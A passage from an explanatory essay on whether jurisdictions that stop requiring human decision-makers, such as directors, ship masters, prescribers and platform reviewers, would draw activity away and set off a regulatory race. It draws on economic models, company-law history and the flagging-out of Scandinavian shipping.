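# Would jurisdictions that stop requiring human decision-makers draw activity away and force others to follow?

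## What is a human-decision requirement, and why might places compete over it?

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a human must make, review or sign a decision, or hold a given role. These rules are old and mostly go unnoticed. For example, a company has human directors, a ship has a captain, and a doctor signs prescriptions. For most of their history, requiring a human added no cost because only humans could do the work, and legislators were concerned with other questions, such as whether the doctor was competent. Now that AI systems can do a growing share of this work, the requirement adds the expense of paying a person and the delay of waiting for one, however good the software becomes.

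When a rule costs firms money, they have a reason to look for a place without it. Suppose one jurisdiction (a country, or a state or province that makes its own law) stops requiring human decision-makers. Business may go there, and other governments may then drop their own rules to win it back. This is called regulatory competition, in which governments change their rules to attract or keep activity that could go elsewhere. Shipowners and company founders have been choosing among legal systems for well over a century. Their choices, and how governments responded, are probably the best evidence on what might happen to requirements for human decision-makers.

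### Five requirements and their wording

Article II of the United States Constitution reserves the presidency for a "natural born Citizen" who is at least thirty-five. Its drafters were not thinking of machines, but the wording excludes them because machines are not born. Many other rules about public office mention birth, age or an oath, and so presuppose a human being without explicitly requiring one.

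Company law is often more direct. Under the Delaware Code, which governs a large share of big American companies, each member of a board of directors "shall be a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other entity that the law treats as a person. This prevents both companies and AI systems from serving as directors.

Some human-decision requirements apply to licensed professions. Under American federal regulations, a prescription for a controlled drug such as an opioid is valid only if it comes from "an individual practitioner", defined as a physician, dentist, veterinarian or other licensed individual. The definition expressly excludes pharmacies and hospitals, so a hospital cannot itself write the prescription, though a doctor who works there can.

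The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every flag state (the country in which a ship is registered and whose law governs it) to make sure that each of its ships is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. "Master" is the legal word for the captain. The drafters did not specify that the master must be human or must be on board, presumably because the question did not occur to them.

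The newest kind of human-decision requirement was written specifically for automated decisions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers platform work, meaning jobs such as delivery and driving that people get through an app. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

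A requirement for a human decision-maker can be harder to remove when the law states it than when the law only presupposes it. To let software sit on a Delaware board, the state legislature would have to vote publicly to amend the statute. Where the text only presupposes a human being, a regulator or a court might remove the requirement by reading a word such as "master" broadly, and few people would notice.

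### Deciding, reviewing and signing

Some rules require a human to make the decision, while others require only that a human be available on appeal. The European Union directive has both. Under Article 10(5), a platform may not close a courier's account unless a person has decided to do so. Article 11, on human review, covers a wider range of decisions, including a refusal to pay for work done, but applies only after the decision has been made. The worker can ask for an explanation, discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Software may therefore refuse a payment, and the refusal stands unless the worker objects. Similarly, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits a fully automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected has a right "to obtain human intervention".

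Requiring a human to make every decision costs far more than requiring one only on appeal. A platform that makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which workers contest 2 per cent, would need enough staff for 100,000 cases under the first rule and 2,000 under the second. If each case takes the same time, the stricter rule is fifty times as expensive, so the platform has a much stronger reason to avoid it.

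Then there is the nominal human decision, which a human being signs but does not in fact make or check. It satisfies the wording of many requirements at almost no cost. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, raised this danger over proposed changes to the GDPR, warning that human intervention could shrink to "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". (The changes are not yet law. EU governments settled only their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records.)

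The platform directive includes safeguards meant to stop people from approving automated decisions without real review. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. But these conditions apply to the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems, and Article 10(5) does not repeat them for the person who decides to close an account. Courts will probably have to decide whether someone who approves four hundred closures in a shift has "taken" four hundred decisions.

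Nominal decisions also make competition harder to forecast. A firm that can comply by having someone sign off has little reason to move, so a loosely enforced requirement may survive for decades while a strict one comes under pressure. A government that wants to attract business can also stop enforcing its requirement without changing the statute.

### Whose rule applies

Whether a firm gains by moving depends on what lawyers call the connecting factor, the fact that decides whose law applies. For speed limits, the connecting factor is where the car is, so a French driver on a German road must keep to the German limit. Where the driver lives and where the car is registered make no difference, so the driver can avoid the German limit only by leaving Germany.

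Recognition is one jurisdiction's acceptance of a company, ship, licence or decision made under another's law. The same trip depends on it, because the driver passed a test in France and Germany accepts the French licence. If Germany stopped accepting it, the licence would still be valid in France, but the driver could not use it in Germany.

Human-decision requirements differ in what ties an activity to a jurisdiction. For a company's board, it is generally the place of incorporation, at least in the United States, so founders in Ohio can choose Delaware's rule on directors, or another state's, by incorporating in that state. For a ship's crew, it is mainly the place of registration, which an owner can change while the ship keeps trading along the same route. The platform directive is much harder to avoid because the European Union applies it to all platform work performed in the Union,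 regardless of where the platform is established. A delivery company that moved its headquarters to a country with no such rule would still need a human to close the account of a courier in Lisbon. To escape the requirement, it would have to give up its European couriers.

Other governments also decide whether to recognize decisions that AI systems make legally elsewhere. A country could license an AI system to prescribe opioids, but a pharmacist across the border would have no obligation to fill the prescription. A company with an AI system on its board would need banks, courts and trading partners elsewhere to treat it as a company like any other, and permission from its home jurisdiction would not guarantee that they do.

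### The feared sequence

The prediction that dropping the requirement in one place will lead other places to drop it too is a sequence of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. One government drops the requirement. The statute book usually settles this, though not where a regulator has reinterpreted a word or stopped enforcing the rule. The motive matters as well. A government in search of foreign business fits the prediction better than one that was tidying up its own law, although the tidying might set off the later steps anyway.

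2. Costs fall there. This calls for the cost of the human being as a share of the whole cost of the activity, before and after the change. If insurers, lenders or customers go on insisting on a person, the saving may be close to nothing. It will also be small if the human decision was already nominal.

3. Activity moves. The evidence would be counts of ships, companies or decisions by place, set against places that changed nothing over the same years. Taxes are a nuisance here, since a firm that moves to pay less tax shows up in the same count. It is also worth knowing whether people and equipment moved or only paperwork.

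4. Revenue follows. Fees and taxes appear in public accounts, so this is fairly easy to check. What counts is their size relative to the budget: a sum that California would hardly notice might pay for a good part of a small island's government. Jobs need a separate count, because a change of registration may bring none.

5. Other governments drop the requirement too. This is the hardest claim to establish. If AI systems become good enough at a job, many governments may stop requiring a human being within a few years of each other, each for its own reasons, and the dates alone will look just like competition. Better evidence would be legislators on record giving lost business as their reason, or a pattern in which the places that lost most gave way soonest.

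The sequence can stop at any point. For instance, many ships could leave a country, and its government could decide to let them go.

### From "laxity" to "the bottom"

The classic statement of the sequence is Louis Brandeis's dissent in the United States Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). Florida had put licence fees on chain stores, and the majority struck down a provision that charged more to chains with stores in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld the law. To explain why a state might reasonably fear large corporations, he described how the states had lost their old limits on them.

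Those limits had once been severe. States capped the capital a company could raise and restricted what business it could do. They also commonly limited who could hold a role, requiring all or most of the founders or directors, or both, to live in the state. According to Brandeis, smaller states that wanted the revenue from charters (the documents that create companies) then removed safeguards from their laws and advertised the result, in a race he described as "one not of diligence but of laxity." He argued that the large industrial states followed because they had concluded it was futile to insist on the limits when any company could incorporate elsewhere, not because they had come to think the limits undesirable.

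New York was the main example. It loosened its company law in 1890, after businesses had begun to take out charters in New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on the New Jersey act, saying that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey. The legislature revised the law again later that year and in 1901. This is unusually good evidence for the fifth step, because the governor gave his reason for approving the charter. But one judge selected these facts to support an argument against big corporations. The same opinion also has a counterexample in a footnote. Arizona and South Dakota made incorporation so cheap that they attracted "wildcat" companies, investors grew wary of anything chartered there, and founders began to stay away.

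In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1974), William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom" in company law and called for federal minimum standards. Later writers changed the phrase to "race to the bottom". People often credit it to Brandeis, but his word, four decades before Cary's article, was "laxity".

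The phrase has since spread to taxes, wages and pollution, and people now use it for almost any loosening of rules. In the stricter sense, a race to the bottom is regulatory competition in which each government lowers a standard that all of them would prefer to keep. Suppose a government stops requiring a person to approve loans because it has concluded that software makes fewer mistakes than loan officers. If its neighbours reach the same conclusion and do the same, the requirement has disappeared across the region without a race to the bottom. If they still want a person to decide, and drop the requirement only because lenders are leaving, they are going through the process Brandeis described.

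## When does competition between jurisdictions lower a standard?

Brandeis thought competition among the states had ruined company law. Many economists think competition among governments benefits people, for much the same reason that competition among shops does. Each view fits some cases, and the economists' models help to tell which, because they specify the conditions under which competition turns out well.

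### People choosing among towns

The case for competition begins with Tiebout (1956), who argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people can show how much they want public goods by choosing where to live. Public goods are things, such as a police force, that everyone in a place shares. The economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market could settle how much of these to provide, because a sensible voter will understate how much he wants them and hope that other people pay. Tiebout agreed that this was true of national governments but argued that it need not be true of towns. A family leaving the city can compare suburbs by their schools, parks and taxes, and its choice shows what it is willing to pay for.

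Tiebout's argument rests on seven assumptions. People can move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and do not depend on a local job (he assumes they live on dividends). Nothing one community does affects its neighbours. Every community has a best size, which depends on something fixed such as the length of its beach. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose them.

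If all this were true, a requirement that humans make decisions would be like any other local service. Residents of towns that wanted a person to look at their insurance claims would pay higher premiums than residents of other towns, and neither group of towns would have a reason to copy the other.

Tiebout also considered what happens when some of his assumptions fail. If moving is expensive, people put up with a worse match. If towns affect each other, as when one sprays its elms against disease and its neighbor benefits, they may have to run some services jointly. His model takes for granted, without listing it as an assumption, that the people who choose a jurisdiction also live under its rules. This is where the model fits human-decision requirements worst, because when an insurer picks a jurisdiction, its claimants live with the result, and most of them had no part in the choice.

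### Towns competing for business

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) added firms to the analysis. In its model, each community sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Capital moves freely between communities, but workers do not. More capital raises local wages, but to attract it a community must lower its tax or allow more pollution. The model assumes that all residents are alike, that they work where they live, and that pollution stays inside the community's border.

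The algebra is short. Let f be output per worker, which rises with k, the capital per worker, and with the amount of pollution that the community allows. Investors insist on a return r after tax, because they can get r elsewhere. The community taxes each unit of capital at t, over and above the cost of the services that the capital uses. Wages are what remains once capital has had its share, f − (r + t)k, and residents also receive the tax revenue, tk. Their income is therefore

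f − (r + t)k + tk = f − rk

The tax cancels out of residents' income, so they gain nothing from it directly, and it drives capital away. Their income is highest when the last unit of capital adds r, the return investors require, to output. But with a tax of t per unit, investors stop bringing capital once the last unit adds r + t, so residents do best when t is zero. With no tax to collect, the community allows pollution up to the point where a little more would add less to wages than residents would pay to avoid it. Nobody outside is worse off, so the choice is also right for society.

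The result no longer holds if t, the tax rate on capital, is above zero. Looser pollution limits then bring in taxable capital, which gives the community an extra reason to loosen them further than its residents' health would justify. Oates and Schwab identify this distortion and another that arises when residents differ from one another.

A government that sells registrations is close to the case of the positive tax. If it charges much more to register a ship or a company than the entry costs to keep, it profits from each new registration and has a reason to offer laxer rules than it otherwise would. The assumption about borders also fails if the sailors or shareholders live elsewhere. So the model that economists cite in favour of competition predicts lax standards in the places most prominent in the history of ship and company registration.

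Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, used the model in 1992 to attack the usual argument for national pollution standards in the United States. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, a reply to critics, Revesz (1997) argued that states competing for industry are selling a good, the right to locate there, and that anyone who approves of competition among sellers of other goods needs to explain why this one is different. He accepted that competition can produce lax standards, for example when a firm is large enough to bargain with a state. But a state with similar power over firms could set standards that were too strict, and he saw no reason to presume that lax standards were the usual result.

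Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, also doubts that a national minimum would cure a race to the bottom if there were one. He imagines one state that is lax on pollution and strict on worker safety, and another with the opposite policies. If the national government imposes strict pollution limits on both, the first state becomes the more expensive place to do business, and it will probably loosen its safety rules to keep its firms. By the same logic, if a treaty required human decision-makers everywhere, governments might compete by lowering the training those people need.

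Revesz treated harm that crosses a border separately, and favoured national action on it. Under American law, each state was assessed on its own air quality, so states had a reason to encourage tall chimneys that carried smoke to their neighbours. The country had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A jurisdiction that licenses automated decisions about people who live abroad is in a similar position, because it collects the fee while foreigners bear the consequences of mistakes.

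### An insurer decides whether to move

All the figures in this example are invented. An insurer handles 1 million claims a year, and the law where it is based requires a person to review each one, at a cost of $6 a claim. Moving to a neighbouring jurisdiction without this rule would save the insurer $6 million a year in reviews but cost it $2 million a year in lawyers, new offices and replacement staff. It would save $4 million a year overall, so it moves.

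Now suppose the old jurisdiction bars the insurer from selling policies there after it leaves, which costs it $6 million in profit. Moving then costs $8 million, including the lost profit, and saves $6 million, so the insurer stays. It also stays if the rule depends on where the claimant lives, because its existing customers would still be entitled to a human review and moving would save nothing.

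| Situation | Review cost saved | Cost of moving | Profit lost | Net gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old market stays open | $6m | $2m | $0 | $4m, so it moves |
| Old market closes | $6m | $2m | $6m | −$2m, so it stays |
| Rule follows the claimant's home | $0 | $2m | $0 | −$2m, so it stays |
| Nominal review at $0.50 a claim | $0.5m | $2m | $0 | −$1.5m, so it stays |

In the last row, someone merely clicks through the software's results for 50 cents each.

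Moving is profitable when the number of decisions that escape the rule, multiplied by the cost of having a human make each one, exceeds the yearly cost of moving plus the profit lost. An insurer with only 200,000 claims would save $1.2 million by moving, which is too little to justify it even if the old market remained open. If moving costs about the same for firms of every size, the largest will leave first, and governments notice those losses most.

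### Two governments

Suppose two governments both have the requirement and both believe it makes their residents better off. Insurers can move between them and keep their old customers. The table shows a score for each combination of the governments' choices. The numbers are again invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
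| A drops the rule | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it, because B's insurers move to A and bring fees and jobs. If B drops the rule, A gets 1 by keeping it, because its own insurers leave, and 2 by dropping it. A does better by dropping the rule either way. B faces the same choice, so both drop it and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Revesz notes that the race-to-the-bottom argument has the same structure.

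The scores change if the claimant's home determines which jurisdiction's rule applies. Insurers then gain nothing by moving, so a government that drops the rule attracts none of them and removes a protection its residents value. Each government scores 3 for keeping the rule and 2 for dropping it, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep it, without needing a treaty or much trust in each other.

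Real jurisdictions also differ in size. Let A be a small island with the same scores as in the first table, and B a large country. When A drops the rule, B loses a few insurers and its score falls from 3 to 2.5. If B also dropped the rule, it would get them back, but tens of millions of its residents would lose the protection, and its score would be 2. B therefore keeps the rule, and the race ends after one step, with the island as a haven and neither jurisdiction having a reason to change.

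*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) reports a related point about taxes from the political scientist Miles Kahler. If governments had raced to the bottom, tax havens would no longer stand out, because every country would be one. A haven that survives for decades with strict neighbours is evidence that activity moved and that many of the neighbours did not follow.

Five conditions decide which of these situations two governments are in:

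- The size of the saving. What counts is the real cost of the human for each decision and the number of decisions.
- The cost of moving. Debora Spar and David Yoffie, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarize, expect races mainly where firms have little money sunk in their present site and can transfer cheaply, where the rules differ a lot between places, and where one firm's product is much like another's.
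- Recognition. If the old market refuses to deal with a company, or to accept a decision, from the new jurisdiction, the saving has to cover the loss of that market.
- Who bears the harm. Residents who suffer from bad automated decisions can vote against the government that allowed them, and claimants abroad cannot.
- How much the revenue matters. The same fees count for more in a small budget than in a large one.

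The evidence for the last condition is limited. In 2007, the political scientist David Konisky studied how American states responded to their economic competitors' environmental rules. He found modest evidence that states with smaller economies were more likely to respond, and little sign of a race to the bottom overall.

### When strict rules spread

Competition can also raise standards. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the California effect, because California's strict rules on car emissions spread well beyond the state. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's rules. It would then rather build one version for everybody, and it may ask its own government to adopt the strict rule, which would also burden rivals that have not yet adapted.

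Vogel and Kagan give four conditions for a strict market to raise standards in another country. The strict market should be large relative to the other country's own, it should be a major destination for that country's exports, the cost of changing the rule should be low compared with the value of access, and the rule should apply to the product rather than to how firms make it. Steel from a dirty furnace is the same as steel from a clean one, so a buyer abroad has no reason to care, and trade law may not allow a government to keep it out. Vogel and Kagan also report research by Jonathan Golub on the European Union that fits this pattern. Rules on products often ended up near the level of the stricter members, while rules on production were often set at what the least strict members would accept. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* finds evidence consistent with the effect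 in developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with stricter emission rules.

Human-decision requirements are mostly rules about how firms make something. A letter refusing a claim reads the same whether a person or a program decided, so on this theory the requirements should not spread through trade. But a government can apply the rule to any firm that serves customers in its territory, as the European Union did for couriers. The rule then works like a product rule, because a firm that does not comply cannot sell there.

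Even so, such a rule will probably affect only that market. The carmaker saves money by building one engine for all its customers, but the insurer in the example saves $6 each time it leaves the human out, so it has a reason to provide human review only where the law requires it.

### How often races happen

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. It argues that a race occurs only if firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. The survey found both conditions only in rare circumstances. More often, politics inside each jurisdiction produced a patchwork of differing rules like the one Tiebout described. Where rules did converge, it was usually through deliberate harmonization or imitation.

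The environmental research that Vogel and Kagan review is the best general evidence against the fear that jurisdictions with looser rules will draw activity away and force others to follow, but it may not carry over well to rules requiring human decision-makers. In that research, pollution rules had little effect on where firms located, partly because complying cost most firms fairly little. Factories are also expensive to abandon. A human-decision requirement might account for a large share of the cost of a decision, and a company that only needs to register elsewhere can move without abandoning a factory.

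Firms also have reasons to avoid the most permissive place. *The Race to the Middle*, in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that American states tend to converge on mainstream rules, partly because companies want a legal system that they already know and that works smoothly with those of other states.

Newer research is less reassuring than the survey. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied state laws that bar environmental agencies from regulating emissions more strictly than federal statute requires, and found that economic competition between states helped spread these laws. Konisky and Woods (2026), in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. They found robust evidence that, as the theory predicts, states relax enforcement when their rivals are laxer but do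 not tighten it when their rivals are stricter. Because the rules were federal, the states were competing through enforcement, and governments could do the same with a requirement for human decision-makers.

These findings are about what governments did, and they are consistent with very few firms having moved. Officials may loosen a rule because they fear losing business, even if the fear is mistaken. The fifth step in the sequence can therefore happen without the third.

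Companies have an interest in encouraging governments to fear that strict rules will drive activity away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and criticizes the assumption that safety rules slow development so much that governments must abandon them. A government usually cannot tell how much moving would cost a firm, and the firm has no reason to reveal that the cost would be ruinous.

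### Does AI make activity easier to move?

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI could make mental work easier to relocate, as the shipping container did for manufacturing. People have to work where they are able and willing to live, but software can move quickly between data centres. The essay predicts that companies will be freer to choose where they operate as AI systems do more of the work, and that firms made up entirely of AI systems would be the freest.

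The insurer example partly supports this argument. Suppose that most of the insurer's $2 million moving cost went on replacing claims staff, and that AI reduces the total to $200,000. If the insurer could still sell in its old market, moving used to save money only when human review cost more than $2 a claim. That threshold is now 20 cents, so the insurer would save money by moving to avoid even the nominal 50-cent review.

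AI can also make required human review a larger share of the total cost by making the other work cheaper. If handling a claim costs $30, of which $6 is the review, the review is a fifth of the total. If software cuts the other $24 to $2, the review becomes three-quarters of the total, and a rival without the review requirement could charge far less.

Customers are harder to move than staff. Inference Magazine concedes that firms have to do business in the major jurisdictions, and that headquarters, managers and shareholders also keep firms where they are. An insurer with no employees would still need Ohio's permission to sell policies in Ohio. If Ohio made human review a condition of the licence, moving the software elsewhere would not exempt the insurer. In the table, cheaper moving cuts the loss in the second row from $2 million to $200,000 and the loss in the third row by the same $1.8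 million, but the insurer stays in both.

Data centres and electricity also limit where AI can run. The essay expects firms to choose places with plenty of computing capacity, cheap power and favourable regulation, and few small islands could supply the first two. But this limit matters less for human-decision requirements, because the location of the computer seldom decides whose rule applies. An island can register a company whose software runs in Texas. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what firms might move to escape a tax on AI, including data centres, model training, ownership of intellectual property and reported profits. Data centres and training need land and power, but firms can often move ownership and profits by filing documents. Avoiding a requirement that depends on the place of incorporation also mostly takes paperwork, which was already cheap before AI.

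AI therefore adds most to the pressure in cases between these extremes, where the law that applies depends on where a firm does its work and the firm's old market will still accept the results.

### Four possible outcomes for AI rules

In *AI regulation* (2025), Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold apply this kind of reasoning to AI regulation as a whole. They argue that governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation, where rules differ so much between countries that companies struggle to serve them all.

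In their account a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, the government decides whether to pursue those that evade, if necessary beyond its borders, and companies can respond by leaving the market. Once many governments are doing this at the same time, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold see four possible results for the world:

1. Multiple local regimes. Countries keep their own rules and put up with some arbitrage.
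2. International harmonization. Governments agree on common rules or recognize each other's, often with the support of companies that are tired of the differences.
3. Unilateral imposition. One powerful jurisdiction sets a strict rule and companies adopt it everywhere because a single version is cheaper, as Apple did with USB-C chargers after the European Union required them. This is the "Brussels effect", which people often invoke for data protection too.
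4. Global fragmentation. Countries insist on their own regimes at any price, and companies build separate products or abandon some markets.

They consider harmonization and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments set their own policies on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where it benefits them. They worry most about a different kind of harmonization, in which companies persuade one government after another to adopt the light rules that suit the industry.

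The paper illustrates its framework with examples but does not test it against data. The framework also covers AI rules in general, many of which affect how a company builds its model. A requirement for human decision-makers usually does not affect the model. An insurer can use the same software everywhere, send claims from one country to a person and let the software settle the rest. Differences between countries therefore cost companies little, which makes the first outcome more likely for these requirements than for most AI rules, at least where the law of the affected person's country applies.

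## Did ships leave countries that required national crews, and did those countries give way?

Shipping meets most of the conditions under which governments are likely to undercut each other. Owners can change a ship's legal home through paperwork, one tanker carries oil about as well as another, and registration fees matter a good deal to a small country. Many of the old maritime countries also required their ships to carry national crews, who were expensive. These rules determined which people could work on a ship, and nobody was proposing ships without people, so their history is direct evidence about competition between governments but only indirect evidence about requirements for human decision-makers.

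### How a ship changes nationality

According to the British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026), every merchant ship must be registered in a country and takes that country's nationality. The country of registration, not the owner's country, is responsible for enforcing the international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. A company in Athens can therefore own a Liberian ship that has a Filipino crew and never visits Liberia.

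Shipowners change flag, or "flag out", by taking a ship off one register and entering it in another, and they often move the company that owns it as well. The main legal obstacle is usually the owner's home government, which can forbid its companies to flag out. Norway did so for decades through its currency law, which barred shipowners from investing in foreign shipping companies without permission.

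### Panama, Liberia and their imitators

An open register, which critics call a flag of convenience, is a ship register that accepts foreign owners and crews. Carlisle (2009), in *Second Registers*, dates the first to 1919, when Panama began to accept foreign-owned ships. American companies soon used it to escape the Prohibition rules on American passenger ships and a federal law protecting seamen. Liberia followed in 1948 with a register run by a company that Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state, had founded. The United States had the most obvious reason to object to these early registers, but Panama and Liberia depended heavily on it, and its defence planners counted on being able to requisition or charter the ships in a war.

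Newly independent countries then opened registers too, including Cyprus in 1964 and Malta in 1973, and at least fourteen more open registers appeared in the two decades after the mid-1980s. Tenold (2000), in *Changes in the Distribution of the World Fleet, 1970-87*, lists the criteria a British committee used in 1970 to identify open registers. Under these criteria, registering a ship is easy, crews can come from anywhere, and the main charge is a yearly fee on tonnage, with little or no income tax. The country is small and does not need a large fleet, though the fees may be a substantial part of its national income. It also lacks the power or the staff to enforce regulations.

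The tonnage figures cannot show how much of the movement the crew rules caused, because owners had several reasons to move their ships. They avoided income tax and the inspection of their accounts that went with it, along with national rules on crew size, minimum wages and, in some countries, where to repair or insure a ship. Some banks also preferred to lend against these ships, because no government was likely to raise the taxes on them or interfere with them.

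Between 1970 and 1987, the share of the world fleet registered in the industrial countries of the OECD fell from 64.5 to 34 per cent. Tenold cautions that not all of this decline was flagging out. OECD companies still owned roughly two-thirds of the tonnage in open registers in the late 1980s, but much of the industrial countries' loss was to Asian fleets, whose share rose from under 3.5 per cent to almost 15. Many of those ships flew their owners' national flags and had cheaper crews. A costly crew rule can therefore lose a country business even if none of its ships changes flag.

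Owners who had left once could easily leave again. When political uncertainty rose in Liberia, its register shrank by 20.7 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) between 1979 and 1982, while Panama's grew by almost 19 million. Singapore opened its register to foreigners in 1968 and offered tax rebates to owners who hired local sailors. The register grew from about 250,000 to almost 8 million gross tons (a measure of a ship's size) in ten years. Singapore then tightened its regulation in the late 1970s, but few ships left its register. It also had a busy port and its own shipping industry, which most countries with open registers lack.

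Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had about 45 per cent of the world's 2.5 billion deadweight tons of shipping registered under their flags on 1 January 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency. Liberia had 447 million tons, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million. The leading owners, however, are Greece, China and Japan. Europeans control about 36 per cent of the world fleet but keep only 16 per cent of it under European flags, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025).

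### What a national crew cost

The best figure for the cost gap comes from a Norwegian government report that Tenold cites. In 1973, wages on a dry-cargo ship of 6,000 to 8,000 gross tons were 40 per cent lower in a low-wage country than under the Norwegian flag, a saving of 600,000 kroner a year. Carlisle puts crews at 25 per cent of a Norwegian ship's running costs in the 1980s, so a 40 per cent cut in wages would have reduced running costs by around a tenth. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different decades. The gap could be much wider. French oil tankers that moved to a register based in Kerguelen, a French island group near Antarctica, could operate at half the cost of those on the ordinary French register, even though 35 per cent of the crew still had to be French.

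A saving of a tenth mattered little while freight rates were high. After the oil price rise of 1973, demand for tankers stagnated just as shipyards were delivering the huge ones owners had ordered during the boom. At times there were more than two ships for every cargo. World seaborne trade was a quarter lower in 1986 than in 1979. Tenold regards this depression as the main reason high-cost flags lost their ships, since owners who had been able to afford national crews no longer could.

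### Norway gives way

In 1975 the Norwegian government's stated policy was that, as a main rule, the country's shipping should consist of Norwegian-flagged ships with Norwegian crews. That year parliament rejected a proposal to accept high costs as grounds for moving ships to foreign flags. In 1979 it allowed temporary transfers for owners who would otherwise have had to sell their ships. By the mid-1980s Norway had replaced its general ban on transfers with a general permission. In a 1984–85 report, the government explained the change by saying that a restrictive policy would "only delay the development towards operation under foreign flags."

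Ships left Norway's register quickly. In 1978, 96 per cent of Norwegian-owned tonnage was on the home register, and by 1987 only 38 per cent was. More than a third of the fleet left in 1986 alone. Tenold traced the ships sold from Norway, which helps to distinguish owners who went bankrupt from those who only changed flag. Norwegians kept managing fewer than one in ten of the ships that moved from Norway to open registers in the 1970s, but more than half of those that moved in the 1980s.

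The idea Norway eventually adopted came from outside its shipping establishment. In January 1984 Erling Dekke Næss, a Norwegian-born shipowner living in Bermuda who had registered whaling ships in Panama as early as the 1920s, proposed that Norway set up its own open register. At first neither the government nor the Norwegian Shipowners' Association took up the proposal, and both thought a general right to hire foreign crews was politically unachievable. Two years later, after several million tons of shipping had left the Norwegian register, the association produced its own version, and the Conservative-led government accepted it within months. The Labour Party, which had opposed the idea because of seafarers' jobs, took office soon afterwards and supported it after studying it for a year.

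Norway's parliament created the Norwegian International Ship Register (NIS) in June 1987. It is a second register, which a traditional shipping country sets up with looser crew rules to stop its ships from moving to foreign registers. Owners could hire foreigners on wages agreed in the sailors' home countries and had to meet only international standards on crew size. The captain still had to be Norwegian, but officials readily waived that requirement.

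This is strong evidence for the fifth step in the feared sequence, in which other governments drop the requirement too. The losses came first, ministers gave them as the reason, and a party that had wanted to keep the rule ended up voting to relax it. But Norway was also trying to save the businesses that depended on shipping. Supporters of the register argued that a Norwegian-run fleet kept shipbrokers, equipment makers, maritime lawyers and lenders in business. Sailors had once been central to that argument but had largely dropped out of it by 1987. The government relaxed the rule at the sailors' expense to keep the rest of the industry.

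### Denmark follows and Sweden declines

Danish shipowners had been asking for cheaper crews for years, and Norway's plan gave them a model. A Danish government report in February 1987 warned that the whole maritime sector might die out. The industry minister announced a Danish second register on 9 June, three days before the vote in Norway. The foreign-flagged share of Danish tonnage rose from around 20 per cent in January 1987 to just over 50 per cent by June 1988, when parliament approved the register. Some owners probably moved ships as a tactic, since each departure strengthened their case. By this time Denmark was responding to Norway's concession to its shipowners as well as to Panama.

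The Danish vote was close. The small Social Liberal Party, which held the balance of power, asked the shipping companies to promise to keep hiring Danes. Six promised, but the largest, A. P. Møller–Mærsk, did not. Danish seafarers on the new register also paid no income tax, so owners could cut their gross pay without reducing their take-home pay. The International Labour Organization ruled in 1989 that the law broke two conventions on trade union rights, partly because it cancelled existing collective agreements. The Danish government never accepted the ruling.

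Sweden's crisis came earlier. The country did not ban owners from moving ships to foreign registers when the tanker market collapsed, so they began to leave in 1973. In 1977 parliament tried to stop them with a law requiring government permission for any transfer to a low-cost register. Owners sold ships abroad instead, about 160 of them between 1975 and 1979, and several of the largest companies later went bankrupt. The Liberals and Conservatives repeatedly proposed a second register from 1987. The proposal came closest to passing in 1992, when the two parties were in government, but parliament voted it down.

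| Fleet under the national flag, million deadweight tons | 1973 | 1980 | 1987 | Second register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 40.1 | 38.9 | 9.7 | Yes, 1987 |
| Denmark | 6.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | Yes, 1988 |
| Sweden | 8.8 | 13.5 | 2.4 | No |

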